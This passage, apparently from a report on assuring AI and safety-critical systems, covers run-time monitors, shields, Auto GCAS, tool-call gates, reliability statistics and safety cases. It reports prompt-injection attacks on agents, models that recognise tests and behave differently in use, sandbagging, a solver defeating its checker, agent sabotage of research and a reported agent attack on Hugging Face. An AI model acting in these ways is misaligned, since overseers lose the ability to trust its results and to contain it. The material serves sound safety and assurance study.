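Cybersecurity is an easier place to start, because the "world" here is largely processors and networks that people designed. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall to protect internet connections between parts of a power grid, water system or air traffic control network. The specification could require the firewall to block every message without valid credentials. A firewall proven to do this would keep out one kind of attacker, but the proof would not show that the grid behind it stays up. ARIA's 2026 call for proposals also offered to fund teams that attack verified components,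 which can reveal assumptions the proofs left out.

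## Enforcing limits while the system runs

A proof about a controller depends on a world model, and for many controllers nobody can find a proof. Nobody can prove, for example, that a human pilot will never fly into the ground. *Run-time assurance* makes it possible to rely on such a controller by letting it act only while a small, verified monitor can still hand control to a verified fallback.

### The Simplex architecture

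Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, explain a common design, the *Simplex architecture*. It repeats these steps many times a second:

1. The main controller, which can be a neural network or a person, proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in after carrying out the command.
3. If the fallback could still keep the machine safe from that state, the command goes through.
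4. If not, the fallback takes control.

A state is *recoverable* if the fallback can keep the machine safe from then on. A machine that starts in a recoverable state always stays in one, because the monitor allows only commands that lead to another recoverable state, and the fallback also keeps the machine in recoverable states. This proof doesn't depend on how the main controller works, so if the controller is a neural network, engineers can retrain it without repeating the proof. They do have to verify the monitor, the switch and the fallback, but these are usually simpler than the main controller because they only have to keep the machine safe, not perform its task well.

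A state can be unrecoverable before anything has gone wrong. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. It hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time.

### A braking vehicle

Suppose a vehicle is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback takes 0.5 seconds to apply the brakes, which then slow the vehicle by 6 m/s². At speed *v*, with reaction time *t* and braking *a*, the vehicle needs a gap of

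vt + v²/(2a).

The vehicle covers 10 metres before the brakes act and 33.3 metres while braking, so the state is recoverable only if the gap is at least 43.3 metres. If the monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, the vehicle covers 2 metres between checks. The monitor therefore has to take over at a gap of 45 metres, because by the next check the gap would be 43 metres, which is too short to stop in.

A wet road might halve the braking, and ice would reduce it further.

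| Road | Braking | Distance before the brakes act | Distance while braking | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 6 m/s² | 10 m | 33.3 m | 43.3 m |
| Wet | 3 m/s² | 10 m | 66.7 m | 76.7 m |
| Icy | 1 m/s² | 10 m | 200 m | 210 m |

If the monitor uses the dry-road figure on a wet road, it takes over at 43.3 metres and the vehicle hits the obstacle at 14.1 metres per second (51 km/h). The monitor, switch and brakes all work as designed, but the world model contains the wrong figure. Engineers could make the monitor always use the wet-road figure, but it would then interrupt many safe manoeuvres on dry roads. They could instead add a grip sensor, which would become part of the trusted base.

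If a recovery ends closer to the limit than the monitor predicted, the model may be wrong. A rising number of takeovers is also a warning sign of a wrong model, because it suggests that the main controller or its surroundings have changed.

Designers must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If it regains control as soon as the danger has passed, control may switch back and forth and wear out the equipment. The fallback can instead keep control until the vehicle has stopped. A gentler design replaces an unsafe command with the closest safe one. This takes more computation but avoids sudden full braking.

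For more complicated machines, engineers may not have a formula for the recoverable states. The monitor can then simulate the fallback from the predicted state. It approves the command if the simulated path breaks no limit and ends in a state where the machine can safely remain, such as parked for a car or flying in circles for an aeroplane. The longer the simulated path, the more a small error in the model matters.

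With this method, even the fallback can be opaque. If the fallback proposes an unsafe path, the monitor rejects it and the machine follows the last path that passed the monitor's check.

### Shielding

A system that learns by trial and error might have to cause accidents before it learned to avoid them. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, prevent this with a *shield*, which blocks unsafe actions both during training and afterwards. To find the recoverable states, they treat safety as a game. The system chooses an action, and the environment responds in the worst way that the world model allows. The calculation goes as follows:

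1. Start with every state that breaks no rule.
2. Remove each state in which, whatever the system does, the environment can force it out of the remaining set.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to remove.

The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

One example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres a second, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds at a time. If the valve must stay open for one more second, a level of 98 litres could reach 100, so the calculation rules out levels of 98 and above. With two seconds to go it rules out 96 and above, and with three seconds 94 and above. The shield therefore prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres. It also keeps the valve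 open until the level reaches 4 litres, because 3 litres could drain before a closed valve could open again.

The full game has only 602 states. Within the shield's limits, the learner can search for the schedule that uses the least energy, although it is not given the relationship between energy use and water level.

The shield has to stay in place after training. If it replaces an unsafe action and the learner receives the reward for the replacement, the learner may keep proposing the unsafe action indefinitely.

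The guarantee also depends on the model of the tank. If the real inflow can reach 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. Once the tank does something the model rules out, the shield stops restricting the learner, because it is designed only for environments that fit the model. The operator needs a separate alarm for when this happens. Tools that raise such alarms are among the aims of Ammann's programme.

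### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

The US Air Force has used run-time assurance on F-16 fighters since 2014. In its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), the unverified controller is the pilot. Flying into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024).

Auto GCAS continually predicts the path the aircraft would take in one fixed recovery maneuver, rolling its wings level and pulling up hard. It compares this path with a digital terrain map and performs the maneuver when the path comes within a safety margin of the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona. His aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, and his instructor's radio calls had no effect. Auto GCAS recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

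In December 2026 a Lockheed Martin executive credited the system with saving at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. Lockheed Martin helped develop the system, and deciding what counts as a save takes judgement. For example, Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* describes three incidents with the F-22, which has a different version of the system. The Air Force Safety Center counts all three as saves, but Lockheed Martin is sure of only one. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* claims the system can prevent 98% of deaths from F-16s flying into the ground. A count of saves can't confirm this, because it leaves out the crashes the system failed to prevent.

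The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. One pilot had warned that a single false alarm would probably make pilots switch the system off. Even a monitor that checked once a second and raised a false alarm once in 100,000 checks would interrupt a pilot about every 28 flying hours. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. The designers used the results to make the system wait until an alert pilot would already have acted. It intervenes no more than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late to avoid a crash.

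Auto GCAS also depends on accurate data. If the navigation unit is faulty, the system might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so it must not act when a system that supports it has failed. An F-16 that crashed in Taiwan in January 2026 did not yet have Auto GCAS. A former F-16 instructor quoted in NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) cautioned against blaming its absence, because the system would not have worked if the mission computer had failed.

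### Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as programs that send emails, issue refunds or delete files. A gate can check each call before it runs and block any that breaks a formal rule, like "confirm who the customer is before issuing a refund". Researchers mostly test such gates against *prompt injection*, in which an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page.

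*NOMOS* (2026) turns written policies into gates. Without the gates, attacks succeeded between 44% and 71% of the time on banking and workplace-messaging tasks, depending on the task and the model. With them, no malicious call that the benchmark counts went through on those tasks, and 1.4% or fewer did on travel tasks. But the gates let through some diverted payments and deletions that the benchmark doesn't count. In one case the gate let the agent email a user's passport and card numbers because the written policy did not forbid it.

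In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025), manipulated inputs led to malicious calls in 98% of cases, and the policies blocked all of those calls. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that when the system also repeated the user's request to the agent, only 10 of 4,745 attacks took effect under one set of policies and 12 under another. In each of these, the agent recommended the attacker's business in its final reply, which the gate did not examine because it checks only tool calls.

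Researchers also have to measure how much useful work a gate prevents. *AgentCap* (2026), for instance, tests its gate on 97 ordinary tasks as well as 949 attacks. Small error rates add up over a long task. If a gate wrongly refuses 2% of legitimate calls, a task that needs 20 calls has a 33% chance of at least one wrongful refusal.

Some of the loss comes from tools that are too general to check. *LEANGUARD* (2026) stops every call whose effect it can't model, including shell commands, which can do almost anything. These commands made up 13% of the calls it stopped in one benchmark. Programmers rely on them, so a coding agent would lose more from this rule than a customer-service agent.

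Gates can also make agents more useful. In *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, one model chose the correct tool call for 99% of prompts in normal operation, but for fewer when an attacker had manipulated its input. Turning on the policy restored some of the lost accuracy, because the model could read why the gate had refused a call and try another. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that simple checks can raise the success rate on ordinary tasks by stopping mistakes that would irreparably corrupt a database.

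### Advice, persuasion and research results

Run-time assurance works for the vehicle because a safe fallback exists, the monitor can detect danger in time, and every command passes through the monitor. Each of these conditions is doubtful when a system's output is text for people to read.

The vehicle's fallback is to stop. An AI medical adviser could stop by saying nothing, but silence may harm a patient who needs to know whether to call an ambulance. Referring the patient to a doctor is a better fallback if a doctor is available in time. If a system has already persuaded someone of something false, ending the conversation doesn't restore the person's earlier belief. A research result can usually wait for review, but if it describes a treatment for an epidemic, people may die during the delay. Nobody can take a result back once others have read it.

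Danger is also harder to detect. The vehicle's monitor measures the gap directly, but no instrument measures the quality of advice, and the flaws in a bad pension plan may take decades to show. In a persuasive conversation, every message may be true and harmless by itself, and there is no equivalent of the vehicle's 43-metre line to mark the point after which the effect can't be undone. A research result may become dangerous only when someone combines it with a later discovery.

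The vehicle's controller can act only through the steering, accelerator and brakes, all of which the monitor can override. Advice takes effect through the people who follow it, and the monitor can't override their actions. An organisation can control some of those actions, for example by requiring a pharmacy's computer to check every prescription, but that check doesn't protect a patient who follows advice to stop taking a medicine.

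### Filters weaker than the model

The monitor could instead check the text itself, with one filter for the prompts a model receives and another for its replies. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that some language models cannot be guarded this way. Their main theorem concerns a prompt filter that runs much faster than the model, and it makes these assumptions:

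- The filter's designers can query the model, but the filter doesn't have full access to its internal workings.
- The filter has to accept innocent prompts with high probability, and there are very many different ones.
- Secure *time-lock puzzles* exist. These are quick to make, but nobody can solve one without a set amount of computing time.

Under these assumptions, for any source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of harmful prompts that the filter cannot distinguish from the innocent ones. Roughly, this is because the model has time to uncover something in the prompt that the filter doesn't have time to uncover.

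A slower filter doesn't remove the problem entirely. Under a weaker cryptographic assumption, Ball and colleagues show that no polynomial-time filter can reliably detect the harmful prompts if the model cooperates with a malicious user. They also prove that, for some definitions of harm, no efficient filter can tell a model's harmful replies from safe ones, even if the filter runs longer than the model.

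Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, but their theorems show only that some models cannot be filtered, and the models people use may not be among them. They accept that the model in their main proof may behave in a contrived way, but reply that contrived weaknesses have led to real attacks before. In 2016, for example, someone stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum contracts that had once seemed purely theoretical. Their warning is reasonable for an opaque system, because its users may be unable to tell whether it has such a weakness.

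One response is to use a filter as capable as the model. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues have proposed guarding AI agents with a "Scientist AI", which explains the world but pursues no goals of its own. Ball and colleagues object that if the guard is as intelligent as the agent and costs about as much to run, there is no clear reason to use the untrusted agent. An operator might still want the agent for tasks that the guard can judge but not carry out. She would then have to establish that the guard is trustworthy.

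The theorems don't rule out simpler checks. Ball and colleagues note that filtering replies is trivial when harm is easy to recognise, as it is when a program compares a power station's output with a 400 MW limit. The prompt theorem also requires a large variety of innocent prompts, so it doesn't apply to a customer-service system that accepts only 50 fixed requests, where staff can approve each reply in advance. The theorem becomes relevant if the company adds a box where customers can type anything.

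## How much evidence a safety-critical use requires

Anyone who relies on an opaque system has to decide how much evidence is enough, and civil aviation sets a numerical standard. American and European regulators expect any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to have a probability of about 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) or less per flight hour. According to European guidance, this figure is based on past accident rates. Serious accidents used to happen about once in a million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that an aircraft has about 100 failure conditions this serious, so they allowed each one a hundredth of that rate, or 10⁻⁹ per hour.

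### The rule of three

Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this target. If a system fails with probability *p* in each hour, its chance of running for *n* hours without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *n* times *p* is about 3. Testers who see no failures in *n* hours can therefore say with 95% confidence that *p* is at most about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the *rule of three*.

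To demonstrate a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, testers need 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take about 340 years. A single failure would raise the total to about 4.7 billion hours. In principle, the count starts again whenever the software changes, which is a serious problem for a neural network that its developers retrain every few months.

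Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, concluded from similar calculations that nobody can measure reliability at this level statistically. They found that even reliability growth models, which extrapolate from how failures become rarer as programmers fix faults, needed far too much testing.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in 1993 by asking how much confidence a clean test record justifies. If every failure rate seems equally likely at the start, *t* hours without a failure give a 50% chance of another *t* hours without one. After 10,000 hours without a failure, the chance of a billion more is only about 1 in 100,000. Anyone who claims much better odds needs evidence besides the test record.

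Cars have a less demanding target than aircraft, but it is still hard to reach by testing. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, RAND Corporation researchers calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars averaging 25 miles per hour around the clock would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Some other comparisons would take hundreds of billions of miles, and *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence before the cars go on sale.

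Testing works well for modest reliability targets. To show with 95% confidence that a program fails at most once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 uses without a failure, which may take an afternoon. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood says the reliability levels that people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". Aviation regulators ask developers to follow a strict process for writing, reviewing and testing software, but don't ask for a measured failure rate.

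Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, objects to relying only on such standards. He argues that people can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Where they can, a developer who only follows the standards may miss a chance to reduce the risk.

### Tests that do not match use

The rule of three assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use, which is often doubtful for AI systems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model that the company had trained to work on long tasks. During limited use by OpenAI staff, the model failed in ways that the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. The earlier tests could have run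 much longer without showing these failures, because they didn't include the conditions that caused them.

A test also becomes less reliable when developers use it to choose between versions of a model. *nostalgebraist's shortform* discusses a developer that ran the same tests on many snapshots during training and used the results to guide training, so the released version was likely to pass whether or not it was safe.

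If a system can recognise tests, its failure rate on them may be far lower than its failure rate in use. Suppose it recognises 999 in every 1,000 tests and behaves perfectly on those, but misbehaves on 1 in 100 of all other requests. About three of 3,000 tests will go unrecognised, so the system has a 97% chance of passing them all. If it does, the testers will conclude that it fails at most once in 1,000 requests, when the true rate in use is ten times higher. More tests of the same kind would help very little.

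David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he left, has warned that the latest models could recognise an alignment test, aim for a good score, and behave completely differently in use, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. In 2024, Anthropic outlined safety arguments for a related case, in which the developers of a hypothetical model could not rule out that it might deliberately underperform on capability tests.

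Designers can sometimes make it impossible for a system to distinguish a test from real use. If a power dispatch program receives only a demand figure, and has no clock, memory or network connection, a test with 600 MW is identical to real use with 600 MW. But an agent that reads emails and web pages gets many clues about whether its surroundings are real. Testers can remove some of these clues by replaying real requests, but they can't be sure they have removed them all.

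### Combining a proof with tests

A proof can cover rare cases that no test would reach, and its assumptions can be checked by testing. For the braking vehicle, engineers can prove that the monitor always takes over in time if the brakes decelerate the vehicle at 3 m/s² or more. They then have to measure whether the brakes achieve this, but a few thousand stops on wet roads are far easier to arrange than billions of hours of driving.

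The proof might be wrong, or it might prove the wrong property. Rushby, in *Reliability of Monitored Systems*, uses *perfection* for what people want from a proof, which is software that never fails in operation, however long it runs. A program can be correct without being perfect, because it may meet a flawed specification. Perfection requires the program to satisfy the safety claims that people rely on.

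Nobody can be certain that a program is perfect, but an assessor can assign a probability that it is. Rushby suggests imagining all the programs that comparable engineering might have produced for the same problem and asking what fraction would be perfect.

The probability that a program is perfect is useful for long periods of operation. Suppose an aircraft fleet will fly 100 million hours. A failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour gives a 9.5% chance of at least one failure. If the assessor is 99% sure that the program is perfect, the chance is at most 1%, even if she doesn't know how often an imperfect version would fail. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection* lists lifetime freedom from failure as one of two problems that such claims could make easier.

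*Conservative claims about the probability of perfection of software-based systems*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, studies how the probability that a program is perfect should change as it keeps working. Suppose an assessor is initially 90% sure that a monitor is perfect, and thinks an imperfect one would fail on 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when it has to act). After 3,000 demands without a failure, she should be about 99.5% sure. But if an imperfect monitor would fail on only 1 demand in a million, the same 3,000 demands leave her barely more than 90% sure. Tests mainly remove doubt about frequent failures, so the proof has to deal with rare ones.

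### Two channels

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, found a way to combine a tested component with a verified one. Channel A is complicated and presumably contains faults, but testers have measured how often it fails. Channel B is so simple, and its developers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. Either one can keep the system safe. The argument is short:

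1. The system fails on a demand only if A and B both fail.
2. B can fail only if it is imperfect, so the chance that both fail is no higher than the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B is perfect or imperfect before the demand arrives, whatever the demand turns out to be. The chance that A fails on a random demand is therefore the same in both cases, and the two probabilities multiply.

So

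P(system fails on a demand) ≤ P(A fails on a demand) × P(B is imperfect).

If channel A fails on 1 demand in 1,000, and there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that channel B is imperfect, the system fails with a probability of at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁶ per demand. Showing this by testing the whole system would take 3 million demands without a failure. The two-channel argument requires only about 3,000 failure-free demands on A, plus good reason to believe that the chance of B being imperfect is no more than 1 in 1,000.

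Multiplying the two channels' *failure rates* would be a mistake. If A and B both fail on the same 1 in 1,000 demands, so does the system. The bound avoids this problem because it allows an imperfect B to fail every time A does.

The 10⁻⁶ figure is an average over the assessor's uncertainty about the system. There is a 99.9% chance that this particular system never fails, and a 0.1% chance that it fails as often as once in 1,000 demands. The bound also leaves out the harm B could do by acting when it shouldn't, as in the false alarms that worried the designers of Auto GCAS.

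#### If channel A is an opaque AI system

Suppose A is a neural solver and B is a verified checker with a fallback plan. Step 3 assumes that A's failures are independent of whether B is perfect. But a solver trained against the checker may learn to produce schedules that the checker wrongly accepts, so A would fail more often when B is imperfect. And if A behaved well only during tests, its measured failure rate would not predict how often it fails in use.

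The safe course is to assume that A always fails. The bound then becomes 1 × 10⁻³, and the user depends entirely on the checker because testing the solver no longer lowers the bound. This bound is a thousand times weaker, but it holds even if the solver produces outputs designed to defeat the checker.

#### Justifying the second number

A 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection is a strong claim. A machine-checked proof supports it, especially if several up-to-date proof checkers accept the proof. The assessor also needs tests of the compiled program and a review that traces each line of the specification to a real hazard.

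A track record would be more convincing. By the rule of three, finding no imperfect programs among about 3,000 comparable ones would support a 1 in 1,000 chance of imperfection with 95% confidence. The programs would all need to have run long enough for their faults to appear, and probably nobody has such a record for verified monitors. The available figures are much less encouraging. One of Wang's colleagues reviewed 300 specified and tested programming puzzles, and about 7% needed correction. With a 7% chance that B is imperfect, the bound in the example rises from 1 in a million to 70 in a million. A safety engineer's specification for a small monitor should be better than an AI-written one for a puzzle, but that does not justify assuming it is 70 times better.

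The two numbers can also be wrong together. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, point out that an assessor's beliefs about them will not be independent. For example, suppose there is a 90% chance that the engineers understood the hazards well and both numbers are 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that they misunderstood them and both numbers are 1 in 100. Each number averages about 1 in 1,000, and multiplying the averages gives 1.2 in a million. But the average of the products is 10 in a million, about eight times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% case.

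### Why independent checks fail together

Combining several checks may not be enough to reach a high target, because checks built separately might still fail together. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They worked from the same specification without cooperating, and every version passed 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran each version on a million random inputs.

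Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, roughly ten times as many as if they had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Some programmers had made the same mistake, while others had made different mistakes in handling the same difficult cases.

A million tests showed that these versions did not fail independently, but no feasible number of tests could show that better versions fail independently at the rates aviation needs. Testers would again need 3 billion hours to confirm directly that two programs fail together less than once in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli therefore argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at these levels. They also find the other arguments for independence too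 weak to treat it as an axiom.

Checks on AI systems are better when they work in different ways, because one can catch an error that another misses. A language-model judge may accept an unsafe schedule because the explanation sounds reasonable, but a program that only adds up megawatts will not make that mistake. All such checks, including proof checkers, will still miss a hazard that nobody specified.

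### A safety case for grid dispatch

In many dangerous industries, operators bring all the evidence together in a *safety case*. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Britain has required one for offshore oil platforms since the 1990s, after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people.

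The writer of a safety case commonly states a main *claim*, uses an *argument* to divide it into smaller claims, and supports each of those with *evidence*. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) uses this layout and adds two useful requirements. The writer must explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the main one, unless they logically imply it, and must address *defeaters*, which are reasons why a claim might be false.

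A short safety case for the three-station grid could describe a neural solver that proposes a schedule every hour and a verified checker that accepts it only if the grid would survive the loss of any one station. Otherwise, the stations follow a fixed fallback plan.

**Claim.** The chance of a shortage is at most 5 in a million per hour, or about 4.3% over a year.

If all five smaller claims in the table are true, no shortage can occur. The chance of a shortage is therefore no higher than the chance that at least one of the claims is false.

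| Smaller claim | Evidence | Rests on | Doubt over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the model, every schedule survives the loss of any one station | Machine-checked proof about the checker and the fallback plan | Proof | 0.1% |
| The computers run the program in the proof correctly | Tests of the compiled program and the hardware | Measurement | 0.1% |
| Demand stays between 500 and 700 MW | Past records, with one exception expected in 10 million hours | Measurement | 0.1% |
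| No two stations fail in the same hour | Maintenance records, with one failure per station in 1,000 hours | Measurement | 2.6% |
| The model leaves out nothing important | Review by engineers, including a check for shared pipelines | Judgement | 1% |

The doubts add up to 3.9%, which is within the limit. Adding them is safe even if the claims tend to fail together, because the chance that at least one fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances. There is no row for the solver because the case assumes nothing about how good its schedules are.

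Suppose a reviewer asks about the fouled boiler that limited East to 250 MW. The table doesn't cover this, because every row depends on the stations' stated limits being correct. The operator could test each station's output every month and add a row with a doubt of 0.3%. That would raise the total doubt to 4.2%, just within the case's limit, and one more defeater of that size would push the total over it.

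The table also helps the operator decide where to spend money. Making the proof ten times more trustworthy would lower the total by only 0.09 percentage points. More reliable stations would lower it far more, as would another review of what the model leaves out.

The 1% for omissions and the 0.1% for the proof look the most precise but are the weakest figures. The first is an engineer's opinion, and the second largely is too, whereas the figures for station failures come from records. If the omissions figure should be 5%, the case fails. Even if every figure is right, the result is about 5,000 times weaker than the aviation target. An operator might accept that because a shortage is usually less deadly than a plane crash, but the table can't show whether the public should accept it.

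### Safety cases for advanced AI

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that companies building the most capable AI systems should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. The 2025 debate-based sketch shows what such an explanation might look like for a system that people can't easily judge. It concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by reporting false results. The developers train the agent through debate, and the case rests on four claims.

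| Claim | Rests on | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has become good at debate | Measurement | It may hold back its best arguments during training |
| An agent that is good at debate is mostly honest | Proofs about idealised debates, and judgement that real training resembles them | A false argument may be too long for anyone to refute |
| The agent stays honest in use | Measurement, with training that continues during use | One serious lie may come before any correction |
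| The company's work can tolerate some errors | Judgement | A single false result may be enough to cause harm |

The sketch concludes that its argument "is not strong with current techniques", but that such sketches are still useful for research. This one formed the basis for the alignment part of the UK AI Security Institute's research agenda. It does seem useful for research, because the table shows which gap each new result would have to fill. For example, a better theorem about debate would strengthen the second claim but not the fourth.

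#### OpenAI's guidelines for training

In September 2026, two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which gives guidelines for deciding whether to continue training a model. It argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledges that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not how people use the finished model.

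Most of the technical evidence consists of measurements. OpenAI wants developers to attack their own sandboxes, using versions of the model from the training run, and close any gaps they find. It also wants them to track whether models recognise when they are being tested, and to set thresholds that block further progress. It says monitors should catch a high share of misaligned actions, and developers should store records of what agents did in a form that nobody can alter. But a team that fails to break out of a sandbox hasn't shown that a stronger model would fail, and developers can measure a monitor's success rate only on kinds of misbehaviour they already know about.

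The final decision depends on judgement. In the process Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the safety case and separately estimates the risk, and the training team would have to respond. The case would then go to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any of whom could veto the training run. Training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a high-priority alert within a set time. If a newly discovered fault could invalidate the safety case, the company would have to start the procedure for pausing all affected runs.

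The dissenting report is a good way to find defeaters, but the people involved all work for the same company and may overlook the same problems. None of the published steps requires a formal proof, though a proof could support narrow rules about which messages may leave the network.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now organised its protections in four layers. OpenAI wrote that it depends heavily on sandboxing and security because it cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It added that the Hugging Face attack showed why sandboxing alone is not enough. Several layers are better than one, but these may fail together, because a model clever enough to escape a sandbox may also be better at hiding its reasoning from a monitor.

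Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, called OpenAI's September guidelines a good aspirational list that would put the company far ahead of current practice. But in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* (2026), he doubted that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system, partly because they work by listing risks. The last row of the grid's safety case has the same problem, but engineers have more than a century of blackouts to help them complete the list.

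AI also has no agreed target that corresponds to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have since proposed that companies should demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model is about to pass a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that they would base the levels partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and that the criteria for passing the first level would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. This would settle when a company must present its evidence, but not how small the remaining risk must be. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders also cannot verify the figures OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.
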